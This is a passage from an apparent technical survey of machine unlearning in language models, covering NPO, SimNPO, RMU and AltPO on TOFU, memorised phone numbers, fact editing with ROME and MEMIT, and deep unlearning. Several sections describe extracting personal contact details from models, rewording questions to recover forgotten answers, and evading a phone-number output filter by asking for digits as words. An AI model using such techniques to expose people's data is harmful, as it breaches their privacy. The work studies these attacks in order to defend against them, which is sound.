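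Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-class classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof does not extend to language models, but the results of experiments on Llama-2-7B were consistent with it. When the forget set had 10 authors, only versions of NPO had a forget quality above 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO with an added retain term exceeded that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain term, it exceeded the threshold even when the forget set contained 90% of the authors.

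A heavier retain term also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. That would bring the model closer to the retrained reference, which also answers questions about unknown authors fluently but with the wrong facts.

Fan and colleagues found a flaw in the way NPO decides when to ease off. At the first update p equals p₀ for every answer, so W is 1 throughout and NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. After that, the weight depends on how far an answer has fallen from its own starting point. An answer that the model knew well, at 0.9, and one that it barely knew, at 0.001, must each become about a hundred times less likely before W drops to 0.02 (with β = 1), although the second hardly needed a push at all. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops p₀ and adjusts for the answer's length in tokens,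 |y|:

L_SimNPO = (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/|y|)), averaged over the forget set.

The weight on each update becomes

W′ = (1/|y|) · 2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|)).

With β = 1, SimNPO gives a weight of 0.095 to a well-memorised 10-token answer, one with a probability of 0.9 per token. A 40-token answer with the same per-token probability gets 0.024, and a 10-token answer with a probability of only 0.1 per token gets 0.018. SimNPO therefore gives the most weight to short, well-memorised answers, which NPO tended to leave in the model. Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality for NPO of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

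Their comparison on Llama-2-7B, with ten authors to forget, shows how much the update rules improved within a year. The last column gives the share of words in each correct answer that the model reproduced in order, for questions about the invented authors it was meant to retain.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
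| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The last column is much less encouraging than the one before it. SimNPO lost almost half of the overlap on authors it was supposed to leave alone, yet its utility score fell by only 0.04. The other six scores in that combined figure, on real authors and general facts, stayed level or rose slightly, which hides the loss. The remaining overlap of 0.54 would matter to someone whose record sits next to a deleted one.

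### Scrambled activations and invented answers

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the probabilities of answers out of its loss altogether. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge, and others have since applied it to TOFU. It acts on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer on the way from input to output. If h(x) stands for the activations at one chosen layer for a text x, and h₀(x) for those of the original model, the loss given in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) amounts to

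L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

averaged over forget texts x_f and retain texts x_r. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c sets how far along it the target lies, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. The number α sets the strength of the second term, which holds the activations for retain texts where they were.

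Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, −1) for a forget text, and the target c·u is (6, 8). The squared distance is 9 + 81 = 90. An update that moves the activations a tenth of the way, to (3.3, −0.1), reduces it to 72.9. The gradient is proportional to the remaining distance, so it shrinks as the activations approach the target, and the loss cannot fall below zero. Once the activations reach the target, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for every text in the forget set, which is the technique listed earlier as obfuscation.

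All these rules train a model to avoid certain answers without specifying what it should answer instead. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) examined the models' replies and found a good deal of nonsense, along with answers that changed the author's name. Forget quality doesn't detect this because it measures the probability of sentences written in advance, not the model's own replies. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether replies about 20 forgotten authors were sensible and fitted the question. NPO scored 0.20 out of 1, despite a forget quality of 0.68, while the retrained reference scored 1.0. Nonsense about one particular person also suggests that somebody had that person removed.

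AltPO, Mekala and colleagues' own method, has the original model write several plausible but false answers to each question in the forget set. It then trains the model to prefer these to the true answer, using ordinary preference optimisation plus a retain term. Using several false answers keeps the model from settling on one. On the same 20 authors, AltPO had a forget quality of 0.74 and scored 0.86 for sensible replies. Training on false answers is harmless when the author is invented, but for a real person it means deliberately training a model to make up facts about them. Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misinformation and suggest withholding answers the model is unsure of.

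### Scores near the ceiling

By 2026 the better methods had little room left to improve on TOFU's main score. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft applied four of these methods to a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The methods' forget quality was as follows.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
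|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |

Model utility was between about 0.48 and 0.53 in every case. Two other methods, which leave the weights unchanged and add examples or learned vectors to the prompt, dropped to 0.006 or less with 20 authors.

A forget quality of 0.999 is a high p-value, which means only that the test found no difference between the unlearned model and the reference. With two authors, the test uses just 40 questions, so the score moves in coarse steps. Scores of 0.999, 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to largest differences of three, five and six questions between the two models. A difference of 12 questions, or 30 percentage points, would still give 0.054 and pass. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a model fails once the difference reaches about 10 percentage points,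 so AltPO's 0.994 on that test is better evidence of forgetting than SimNPO's 0.999 on two authors.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on the forget set in some form and 30 without it, then checked how well each of 12 scores distinguished the two groups. The truth ratio did best, and when given one model from each group, it ranked them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 79% for simple word overlap.

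The truth ratio did much worse in a recovery test, which checks whether removed information comes back. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set and compared how fast they and the reference model learned the answers. A result of 1 would mean the unlearned models learned no faster than a model training on the invented authors for the first time. The truth ratio's result was 0.43, so many models that had seemed to forget the answers relearned them unusually quickly. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest, was the most dependable score overall.

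The choice of score also changes which method ranks highest. Dorna and colleagues combined measures of memorisation, privacy and utility. Under that scheme, SimNPO (0.53) and RMU (0.52) came close to the retrained reference (0.58), while NPO and AltPO scored only 0.15. In the table above, by contrast, RMU lags behind. NPO and AltPO lost most of their points on membership inference attacks, because their answers to the forgotten questions differed too much from the reference's. Results also depend on tuning. For the same task of forgetting ten authors with Llama 2, Fan and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO, and Mekala and colleagues reported 0.24.

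### Asking the same questions differently

Each question in TOFU has a plain, fixed wording. Gupta and colleagues, whose results Microsoft Research presented on its blog in November 2026, tested whether rewording the questions would bring the forgotten answers back. They took the models that had forgotten two authors and had another language model rewrite each of the 40 questions in eight broad styles. Some styles only changed the framing, while others pressed the model to comply. When a version failed, the second model revised it and tried again. Across four unlearning methods, this produced 1,280 answers. A language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

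On average, NPO leaked in 72.8% of trials, SimNPO in 74.7%, AltPO in 75.3% and RMU in 84.3%. What the paper calls the unprotected base model leaked in 87.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the unlearning methods removed very little, though they had looked almost perfect on plain questions.

Some of these leaks are clear. The model treated with NPO reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of one author's parents had shaped his writing. The AltPO model generated the claim that an invented Kuwaiti author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Neither is a plausible guess, so the information was still in the weights, although forget quality did not detect it.

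The percentages are far less certain. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and the judge both raises false alarms and misses real leaks. One member of the team read ten answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. The judge had flagged seven of the ten, and the human reader found leakage in five of those. One of the two false alarms scored 0.739, although the model had made an author's parents an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer. The other scored 0.213. The third disagreement was a genuine disclosure that scored 0.190 and so did not count. RMU had the highest leak rate, but none of its three answers in the audit clearly disclosed a fact, and two of them described a novelist as an expert on computer programming. Ten hand-picked answers are too few to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. But repeated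 attempts make any error rate more damaging, because every revision gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

They also point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.92) with word overlap between the model's answer and the true one. This is weak support, because much of the overlap doesn't depend on having learned the facts. TOFU's answers tend to repeat the question, and Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had an average overlap of 0.36 before it was trained on any text about the invented authors.

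Some facts can be guessed. The paper's main example of a leak is SimNPO correctly naming Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never read about him could guess that from his surname. It could also guess that he is male, another leak confirmed in the audit. The obvious control is to ask the retrained reference model the same reworded questions. Gupta and colleagues needed a reference model to calculate forget quality, but they report no such test. They also do not define the "unprotected base model". The term most naturally means the fine-tuned model before unlearning, but elsewhere the paper uses "base" for Llama before it had learned about the invented authors.

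The missing control could change the conclusion a great deal. Assuming 87.5% is the rate before unlearning, a reference score of 10% would leave 77.5 points for unlearning to remove, and NPO's reduction of 14.7 points would be about a fifth of them. If guesses and false alarms raised the reference score to 60%, there would be only 27.5 points to remove, and the same reduction would be more than half of them. One result is evidence against guesswork as the whole explanation. Answers that anyone could guess should leak whichever method is used, but different methods' leakage scores on the same questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.29 or less. However, a noisy judge would also weaken the correlation.

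Translation seemed to recover almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues asked the original questions in seven other languages, without any pressure, and only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks, meaning that their word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. German had the highest rate, 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. One would expect this pattern if the models replied in the language of the question and the scoring compared those replies with English text, because a correct answer in Arabic shares almost no words with its English version. The paper describes a check on the translated questions but no translation of the reference answers. It also gives no leak rate in these languages for the model before unlearning, so the 2.95% is weak evidence about whether the facts were gone.

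### Offering evidence of deletion

Someone who asks for deletion has no way to run any of these tests against a reference model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, a proposal from November, want the company to produce evidence that it changed the model in response to the request. Their audit score compares the model before and after unlearning. For each answer it calculates

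G = average over tokens of (log p₀ − log p),

where p₀ is a token's probability in the old model and p its probability in the new one. If the old model gave each token of an answer 0.9 and the new one gives 0.09, then G is 2.3. An answer that has not changed has a G of zero. The company passes the audit if G reliably separates the deleted data from the retained data.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods for this property, forgetting, retention, and how well they hide the deletion from outsiders. None did well on all four. Gradient ascent failed the audit. Gradient difference and RMU passed it, but their odd answers revealed the deletion.

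The proposed remedy has two stages. The first applies to methods that fail the audit. It trains the unlearned model further until G reaches at least 6 on the deleted data, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before, while keeping G near zero on the retained data. This makes the model more conspicuous to outsiders, so the second stage changes how the system answers. The original model drafts a reply, and the system calculates G for it. If G is too high, the system discards the draft and generates another with the offending words blocked. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the average scores for forgetting and retention both rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90.

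But the product still runs the original model, which retains everything it learned about the deleted person. The system as a whole has an output filter, but anyone who stole its weights would have the data. They would also have both versions of the model. Wu and colleagues reconstructed deleted text using the same difference in log probabilities as G, which is deliberately enlarged here. The person who made the request must also trust the company's calculation.

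The audit can fail a company that deletes data properly. If the old model had barely memorised someone's record, retraining without it would leave the probabilities almost unchanged and G close to zero. This rarely happens on TOFU, because the model memorised nearly every answer. On ordinary data, a company that retrained from scratch might fail the audit, while one using the two-stage method could pass and keep the old model in service.

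## Removing a phone number from a language model

A model can guess some facts about an invented author, such as a birthplace from a surname, but the digits of a phone number follow from almost nothing else about its owner. A model that gives the right digits has very probably memorised them, and once it has really lost them, it cannot work them out again.

### Contact details that models recite

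For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 600,000 samples of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They checked 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In an example from Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, GPT-2 was given the opening "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg..." and produced one person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web, so the model had become the main place to find it.

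Commercial chatbots had the same weakness. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the phone numbers in its training data a model can recite, which these counts don't show. They used the Enron emails, about half a million public messages from a failed energy company. They took seven models with between 70 million and 6 billion weights, all trained on a collection that includes these emails, and listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers there. From 315,000 answers they recovered 1,843 of the addresses (2.1%) and 1,091 of the numbers (4.0%). The attack needs little skill. The largest model produced an average of 76 real phone numbers per 5,000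 answers when given only a blank email header, and 180 when given the first words of real Enron emails.

How often a number occurs in the training data makes a large difference.

| Occurrences in the training data | Phone numbers | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–45 | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
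| 46 or more | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |

A number in an email signature easily reaches the bottom row because every reply copies it. The result in the top row may be partly due to chance. Numbers within one company often share their first six digits, so a model that has learned those and guesses the other four will sometimes produce a colleague's real number. Makhlouf and colleagues make a similar point about addresses of the form first.last@enron.com. A correct guess still exposes someone, but deleting that person's record would not prevent it.

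### Feed-forward layers as memories

If a model has memorised a number, it may be possible to find the weights responsible and change only those. The search usually starts in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical language model. They process the activations at each word separately, while the attention layers carry information from one word to another. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward layer as

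FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V,

where x is the list of activations at one word, K and V are tables of weights, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The layer compares x with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds to its output. If x matches the first key with strength 0.2, the second with strength 1.5 and no others, the output is 0.2 times the first value plus 1.5 times the second.

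Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a model trained on Wikipedia and had graduate students examine the texts that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and another to passages about television shows. Some values in the upper layers favoured a suitable next word, such as "each" after "when bees and wasps resemble".

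But a phone number is unlikely to have its own row. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring word in the layer's output was not the highest-scoring word for any single memory.

### Overwriting a fact with ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter most with a procedure called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

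1. The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle".
2. The second run adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one word and one layer, to see how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single set of activations in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Further tests indicated that most of this effect came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the model.

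Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the value table of one such layer. Written as a matrix W that turns a key k into an output Wk, the table becomes

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here k* is the key that the model computes on reading the subject's name, and v* is an output that leads it to the new answer. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which the experimenters estimate from Wikipedia. The new table gives exactly v* for k*. Any other key k also receives part of the change, namely the fraction

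(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

In a simple case where C has no effect and k* is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) receives none of the change and the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of it. If the second key belongs to someone with a similar name, the edit affects that person's details too. Including C reduces such side effects by directing the change away from keys common in ordinary text.

To remove a phone number, an engineer can choose v* so that the correct digits become unlikely. But the edit depends on the owner's name, so it may not work when someone gives the number and asks whose it is. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME did much worse on tests with reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited sentence. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also shows that the altered weights can reveal which layer somebody edited and what kind of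 fact the edit concerned.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands of edits at once. For each layer it calculates

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where Δ is the change to the table, K₁ contains the keys of all the edits, R contains the changes in output they need, and C₀ plays the same role as C. MEMIT spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. The first makes a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes up the rest.

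After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, which made the edits in one batch, and 21.0% of the time with ROME, which had to make them one at a time. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. Deletion requests, however, arrive over months and years rather than in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated MEMIT edits also make the model gradually forget other facts, although it lost earlier edits only about a third as often as with ROME.

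*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter form of protection. If the matrix K₀ contains the keys of the facts to be kept, the method multiplies the change by a projection P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the layer's output for every protected key stays the same. This works well if the phone number's key points in a different direction from the protected ones. If the protected key is (0, 1) and the phone number's key is (0.1, 0.995), the projection leaves only (0.1, 0), so the change has to be about ten times as strong. If the two keys are identical, no edit is possible.

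### Demoting the digits with REVS

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) starts from the secret, unlike ROME and its successors, which start from the person's name. A secret such as an email address consists of several tokens, and an attacker needs all of them, so REVS targets only the two rarest.

For each target token, REVS finds the layers whose output already ranks that token highly. In those layers, it selects the values that are strongly active on the prompt and favour the token. It converts each value into a list of scores for the whole vocabulary, lowers the target's score, and converts the list back into weights. It repeats this until the token ranks low enough. The other scores stay roughly the same, so the model should lose little else.

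Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The model had memorised real email and web addresses during its original training, and they fine-tuned it to memorise invented US social security numbers. Their overall score, out of 100, combines how far the secrets fell in the ranking with how many similar secrets the model could still reproduce. For social security numbers, the score also covers prompts not used in the unlearning.

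| Method | Social security numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 89.6 | 62.4 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 37.0 | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 24.7 | 35.4 | 17.5 |
| NPO | 12.0 | 32.8 | 17.8 |
| RMU | 16.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |

The social security numbers are the closest match to phone numbers, and REVS did best on them by a wide margin. This may be because they are digits, or because the model had learned them recently through fine-tuning. Removing them also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 47.8 to 44.2, and Ashuach and colleagues suspect that editing number tokens caused the drop. When REVS removed email addresses, the model also lost about a third of those it was supposed to keep.

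They also tried to recover the secrets from inside the model by listing the tokens that each layer ranked highest. They included the lowest-ranked tokens too, since a method that pushes the right digits to the bottom makes them easy to spot. REVS resisted these attacks best in every test except the one on Llama 3's email addresses, where it came a close second.

### Looking in the wrong place

All these methods depend on finding the right weights, and there is evidence that they often don't find them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that an edit's success did not depend on whether it targeted the layers that causal tracing identified.

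Switching off neurons found using one language also works less well in others. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, fine-tuned models on English texts containing names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses, then used an existing method to find and switch off the neurons linked to such details. Their measure of leakage fell by 23.2% for questions in English, but by only 10.0% to 13.8% for questions in five other languages. Targeting both language-specific neurons and those shared across languages worked better.

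Nobody can check where an ordinary model stores a phone number, because the only way to look for it is with another locating method. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, July 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before training. The researchers divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random across almost the whole model. They then continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of general text and text about these people. General text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. With shares of 1% or 2%, the models could not memorise the details.

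Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set. For each type of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), the test used 100 people whose details the model was meant to forget and 100 whose details it was meant to retain. The model could reproduce all of these details beforehand.

The location score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight assigned to the forget groups shows stronger signs of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere. A method that changes weights without regard to their location scores 0.5, and one that targets the right weights perfectly scores 1. Boglioni and colleagues measured these signs in several ways, such as how far a weight had moved and whether it had reversed the change that planted the data, and used each method's best score.

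For email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which uses gradients to select parts of the model to update, both scored 0.500. SimNPO, among the strongest methods on TOFU, scored 0.515. All three therefore changed the relevant weights barely more than the other weights. OracleGrad scored 0.915, as expected, because it applies gradient difference only to the weights where the forget set is known to be. It also removed the addresses most thoroughly. After OracleGrad, the model predicted 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses correctly, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO, 36.8% after MemFlex and 63.2% after AlphaEdit.

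Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the addresses. They fine-tuned each model briefly on questions about other people whose details it had memorised, then asked it for each forgotten address 200 times. Many people's addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad.

This supports the idea that knowing the location makes removal more durable. But SimNPO and OracleGrad use different losses and update different weights, and the test did not include gradient difference without knowledge of the location, so the losses may explain part of the result. Email addresses are also fairly predictable from names, so with 200 attempts a model might guess some that it no longer stores. In the larger model, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked mostly the same people's addresses. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that these were harder to unlearn, but they may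 have been easier to guess.

### The results for phone numbers

Phone numbers avoid most of the guessing problem, and for them the advantage of knowing the location largely disappears from the recovery test. The appendices to LACUNA give these results:

| Model size | Method | Location score | Tokens of forgotten numbers still correct | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 39.4% | 0.0 |
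| 1 billion | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.5% | −1.9 |
| 1 billion | SimNPO | 0.515 | 1.7% | −2.6 |
| 1 billion | OracleGrad | 0.914 | 6.3% | −0.9 |
| 7 billion | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 29.5% | +0.1 |
| 7 billion | MemFlex | 0.500 | 9.9% | +0.2 |
| 7 billion | SimNPO | 0.512 | 1.1% | −30.8 |
| 7 billion | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 11.0% | −0.4 |

SimNPO removed the numbers at least as thoroughly as OracleGrad, without using any information about where they were. A footnote adds that the numerical fields (phone numbers and driver's licence numbers) were equally hard to recover after either method. It also reports another exception, that MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7-billion-weight model. Boglioni and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work.

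A better reason to want the location is to limit damage to the model's other knowledge. The last column measures that damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. SimNPO lowered the larger model's score by 30.8 points, probably most of its margin above guessing, while OracleGrad lowered it by 0.4. Gentler settings might have reduced the damage, since the experimenters tuned every method on other types of data. The table doesn't show a different problem with MemFlex. After MemFlex was applied, the model still ranked the right tokens first in nearly all the answers it was meant to keep, but it gave those answers a probability of less than 1%, so it would rarely produce them if it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

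SimNPO's 1.1% in the larger model may also be too low, since a model retrained without the phone number would still get any hyphens and the occasional digit right.

These tests were also easier than a real request because when the forget set contained phone numbers, the retain set contained a different type of detail. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods, especially AlphaEdit, removed little in early trials when both sets contained the same type. The questions about both sets had the same format and produced overlapping activations, so stronger settings damaged the retained answers almost as much as the forgotten ones. This is the case of the nearly identical keys, where protecting one prevents changes to the other.

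A real removal request may well require the model to keep other phone numbers. Half of the contact details found in GPT-2 belonged to businesses, and a company that removes a private number will want its model to keep giving out the number of a hospital or a helpline. LACUNA's main results don't show whether any method can remove one number and keep the others.

Boglioni and colleagues also doubt that ordinary models store memories in such well-defined places. They suggest confining any real personal data used in training to chosen weights from the start, much as FlexOlmo does with whole datasets.

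### When one person's deletion exposes another

Even perfect removal of one person's details can expose another person's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with real Enron email addresses inserted, each only once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages and recorded every inserted address in its output. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, and used the same prompts again. The new model did not produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The prompts stopped producing inserted addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

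Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also made the model reveal addresses it hadn't revealed before. In five trials, the models with deletions always revealed more addresses than models retrained on the unchanged data, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. In the terms used earlier, the deleted addresses had negative cross-influence on the newly revealed ones.

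The newly revealed addresses had been close to appearing from the start, since the first model already gave them a much higher probability than the ones that never came out. The test's design may explain part of the effect. The model gave only one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next words. Once the most likely address was gone, the next one could take its place, though a more persistent attacker might have found it in the first model too. The result is therefore better evidence of what a given attack will reveal than of how firmly the model had memorised each address.

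Adding data can expose people too. Doubling the number of addresses in the fine-tuning data raised the number recovered from 57 to 283 when the model chose among several likely words, and some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the data. Later training on similar text can also make a model produce an address that seemed safe. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the later passages containing matching names and retrained the model, all but ten of the addresses stopped appearing. A company that checks its model once for someone's details therefore can't assume the result will hold after the next update.

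The experiments covered only email addresses and exact retraining. Much of the later exposure came from names shared between addresses. Phone numbers have less in common with one another, so the effect on them could be weaker.

### Blocking everything that looks like a phone number

A filter on the model's output can protect people who never asked for deletion, including anyone whose number the model starts to output after someone else's is removed. The simplest filter blocks any string with the format of a phone number. It takes almost no computation, leaves the model's other abilities intact and works no matter which weights store the number.

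But it also blocks a lot that isn't memorised. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model produced an average of 939 different strings formatted as phone numbers, only 15 of which matched numbers from the Enron emails. Some of the rest may have come from other training data, but most were probably invented. Blocking invented numbers does little harm, and may help if one happens to belong to someone, but blocking the number of a hospital or a helpline is a real loss.

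A user can also get around a filter that looks for a fixed format by asking for the digits as words or one per line. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) cites research that found language models better at recognising personal details than fixed patterns are. A filter based on a language model would catch more of these variations, but it needs more computation and also makes mistakes.

Blocking only the numbers that people have asked to remove would leave the helpline's number available, but the company would have to keep a list of the blocked numbers. Storing them in scrambled form helps little unless the scrambling uses a secret key, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer can try them all.

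Any filter leaves the number in the model's weights, so it is doubtful that a filter alone satisfies a request under the right to erasure. Anyone who has the weights, for example because the company released them, can run the model without the filter.

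## Removing a widely known fact

The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is about as short as a phone number, but it is much harder to remove from a language model. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, searched Dolma, the text collection used to train the open model OLMo, and found "France" and "Paris" within 200 tokens of each other about 18.4 million times. Most phone numbers in the Enron emails appeared fewer than 14 times. Many of the passages about France and Paris imply that Paris is the capital without stating it, for example by mentioning that the French parliament meets there. A model could therefore infer the fact without being trained on a sentence that states it.

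### The effect of repetition

To study repetition on its own, Krishnan and colleagues trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. For a sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies, worded differently but with the same facts. The team also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, who later served as the retain set. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions about the other half, whether a person had many biographies or few.

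The unlearning step used only questions and answers. In the smallest model, gradient ascent brought the score on questions about people's employers well below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it still named many of the employers, and its score was about 20 points higher for the people who appeared more often in its training data. SimNPO left a similar gap. After refusal training, the completion score never fell below 98% for either group, so the model had learned to answer questions with "I don't know" but had forgotten almost nothing. Larger models retained more of the biographies after gradient ascent.

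Krishnan and colleagues then tried to remove real facts from a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights. They sorted the facts into three groups by how often the two names in each fact occurred together. They tried to remove either the rare or the frequent group and used the middle one as the retain set. For capitals, the median count was 4,897 in the rare group and about 1.7 million in the frequent one. When the damage to its general abilities was similar, the model usually kept more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. In cases where it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false test, which gave it a question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False".

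The 99% probably overstates what the model still knew. Every question in that test came with its correct answer, so a model that tended to answer "True" would score well without knowing any capitals. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the scores for rare facts fell further.

The pattern was also less consistent for facts about who wrote a book. One reason may be that the counts are a poor guide to how well known a book is. The rare group includes the fact that Shakespeare wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", with a count of 128, presumably because few people write out the full title. Frequent facts are also likely to have more facts connected to them, which could itself make them harder to remove. The invented biographies avoid both problems, so they are better evidence that repetition itself matters, although only in very small models.

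### When other facts give the answer away

Suppose a model knows an invented family in which Ada is Ben's mother, and someone wants that fact removed. The model also knows the following:

- Ada's child is Ben.
- Ben's father is Carl, and Carl's wife is Ada.
- Ben's sister is Dora, and Dora's mother is Ada.

If there are no stepparents or half-siblings, each line is enough to work out who Ben's mother is. To prevent this, an engineer has to delete the original fact, the first line, and one fact from each of the other two lines, which makes four deletions instead of one.

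It also matters which facts the engineer deletes. Suppose the model also knows that Dora's father is Carl, and the engineer deletes "Ben's father is Carl" and "Dora's mother is Ada". The model can still infer that Carl is Ben's father, because Carl is the father of Ben's sister, and it still knows that Carl's wife is Ada. Deleting "Ben's father is Carl" and "Ben's sister is Dora" instead works, because nothing then connects Ben to the rest of the family.

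Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. A minimal set is a group of deletions that achieves this and would fail if any one of them were left out. If U is the set of facts that a method actually removed and M is a minimal set, the method's recall is

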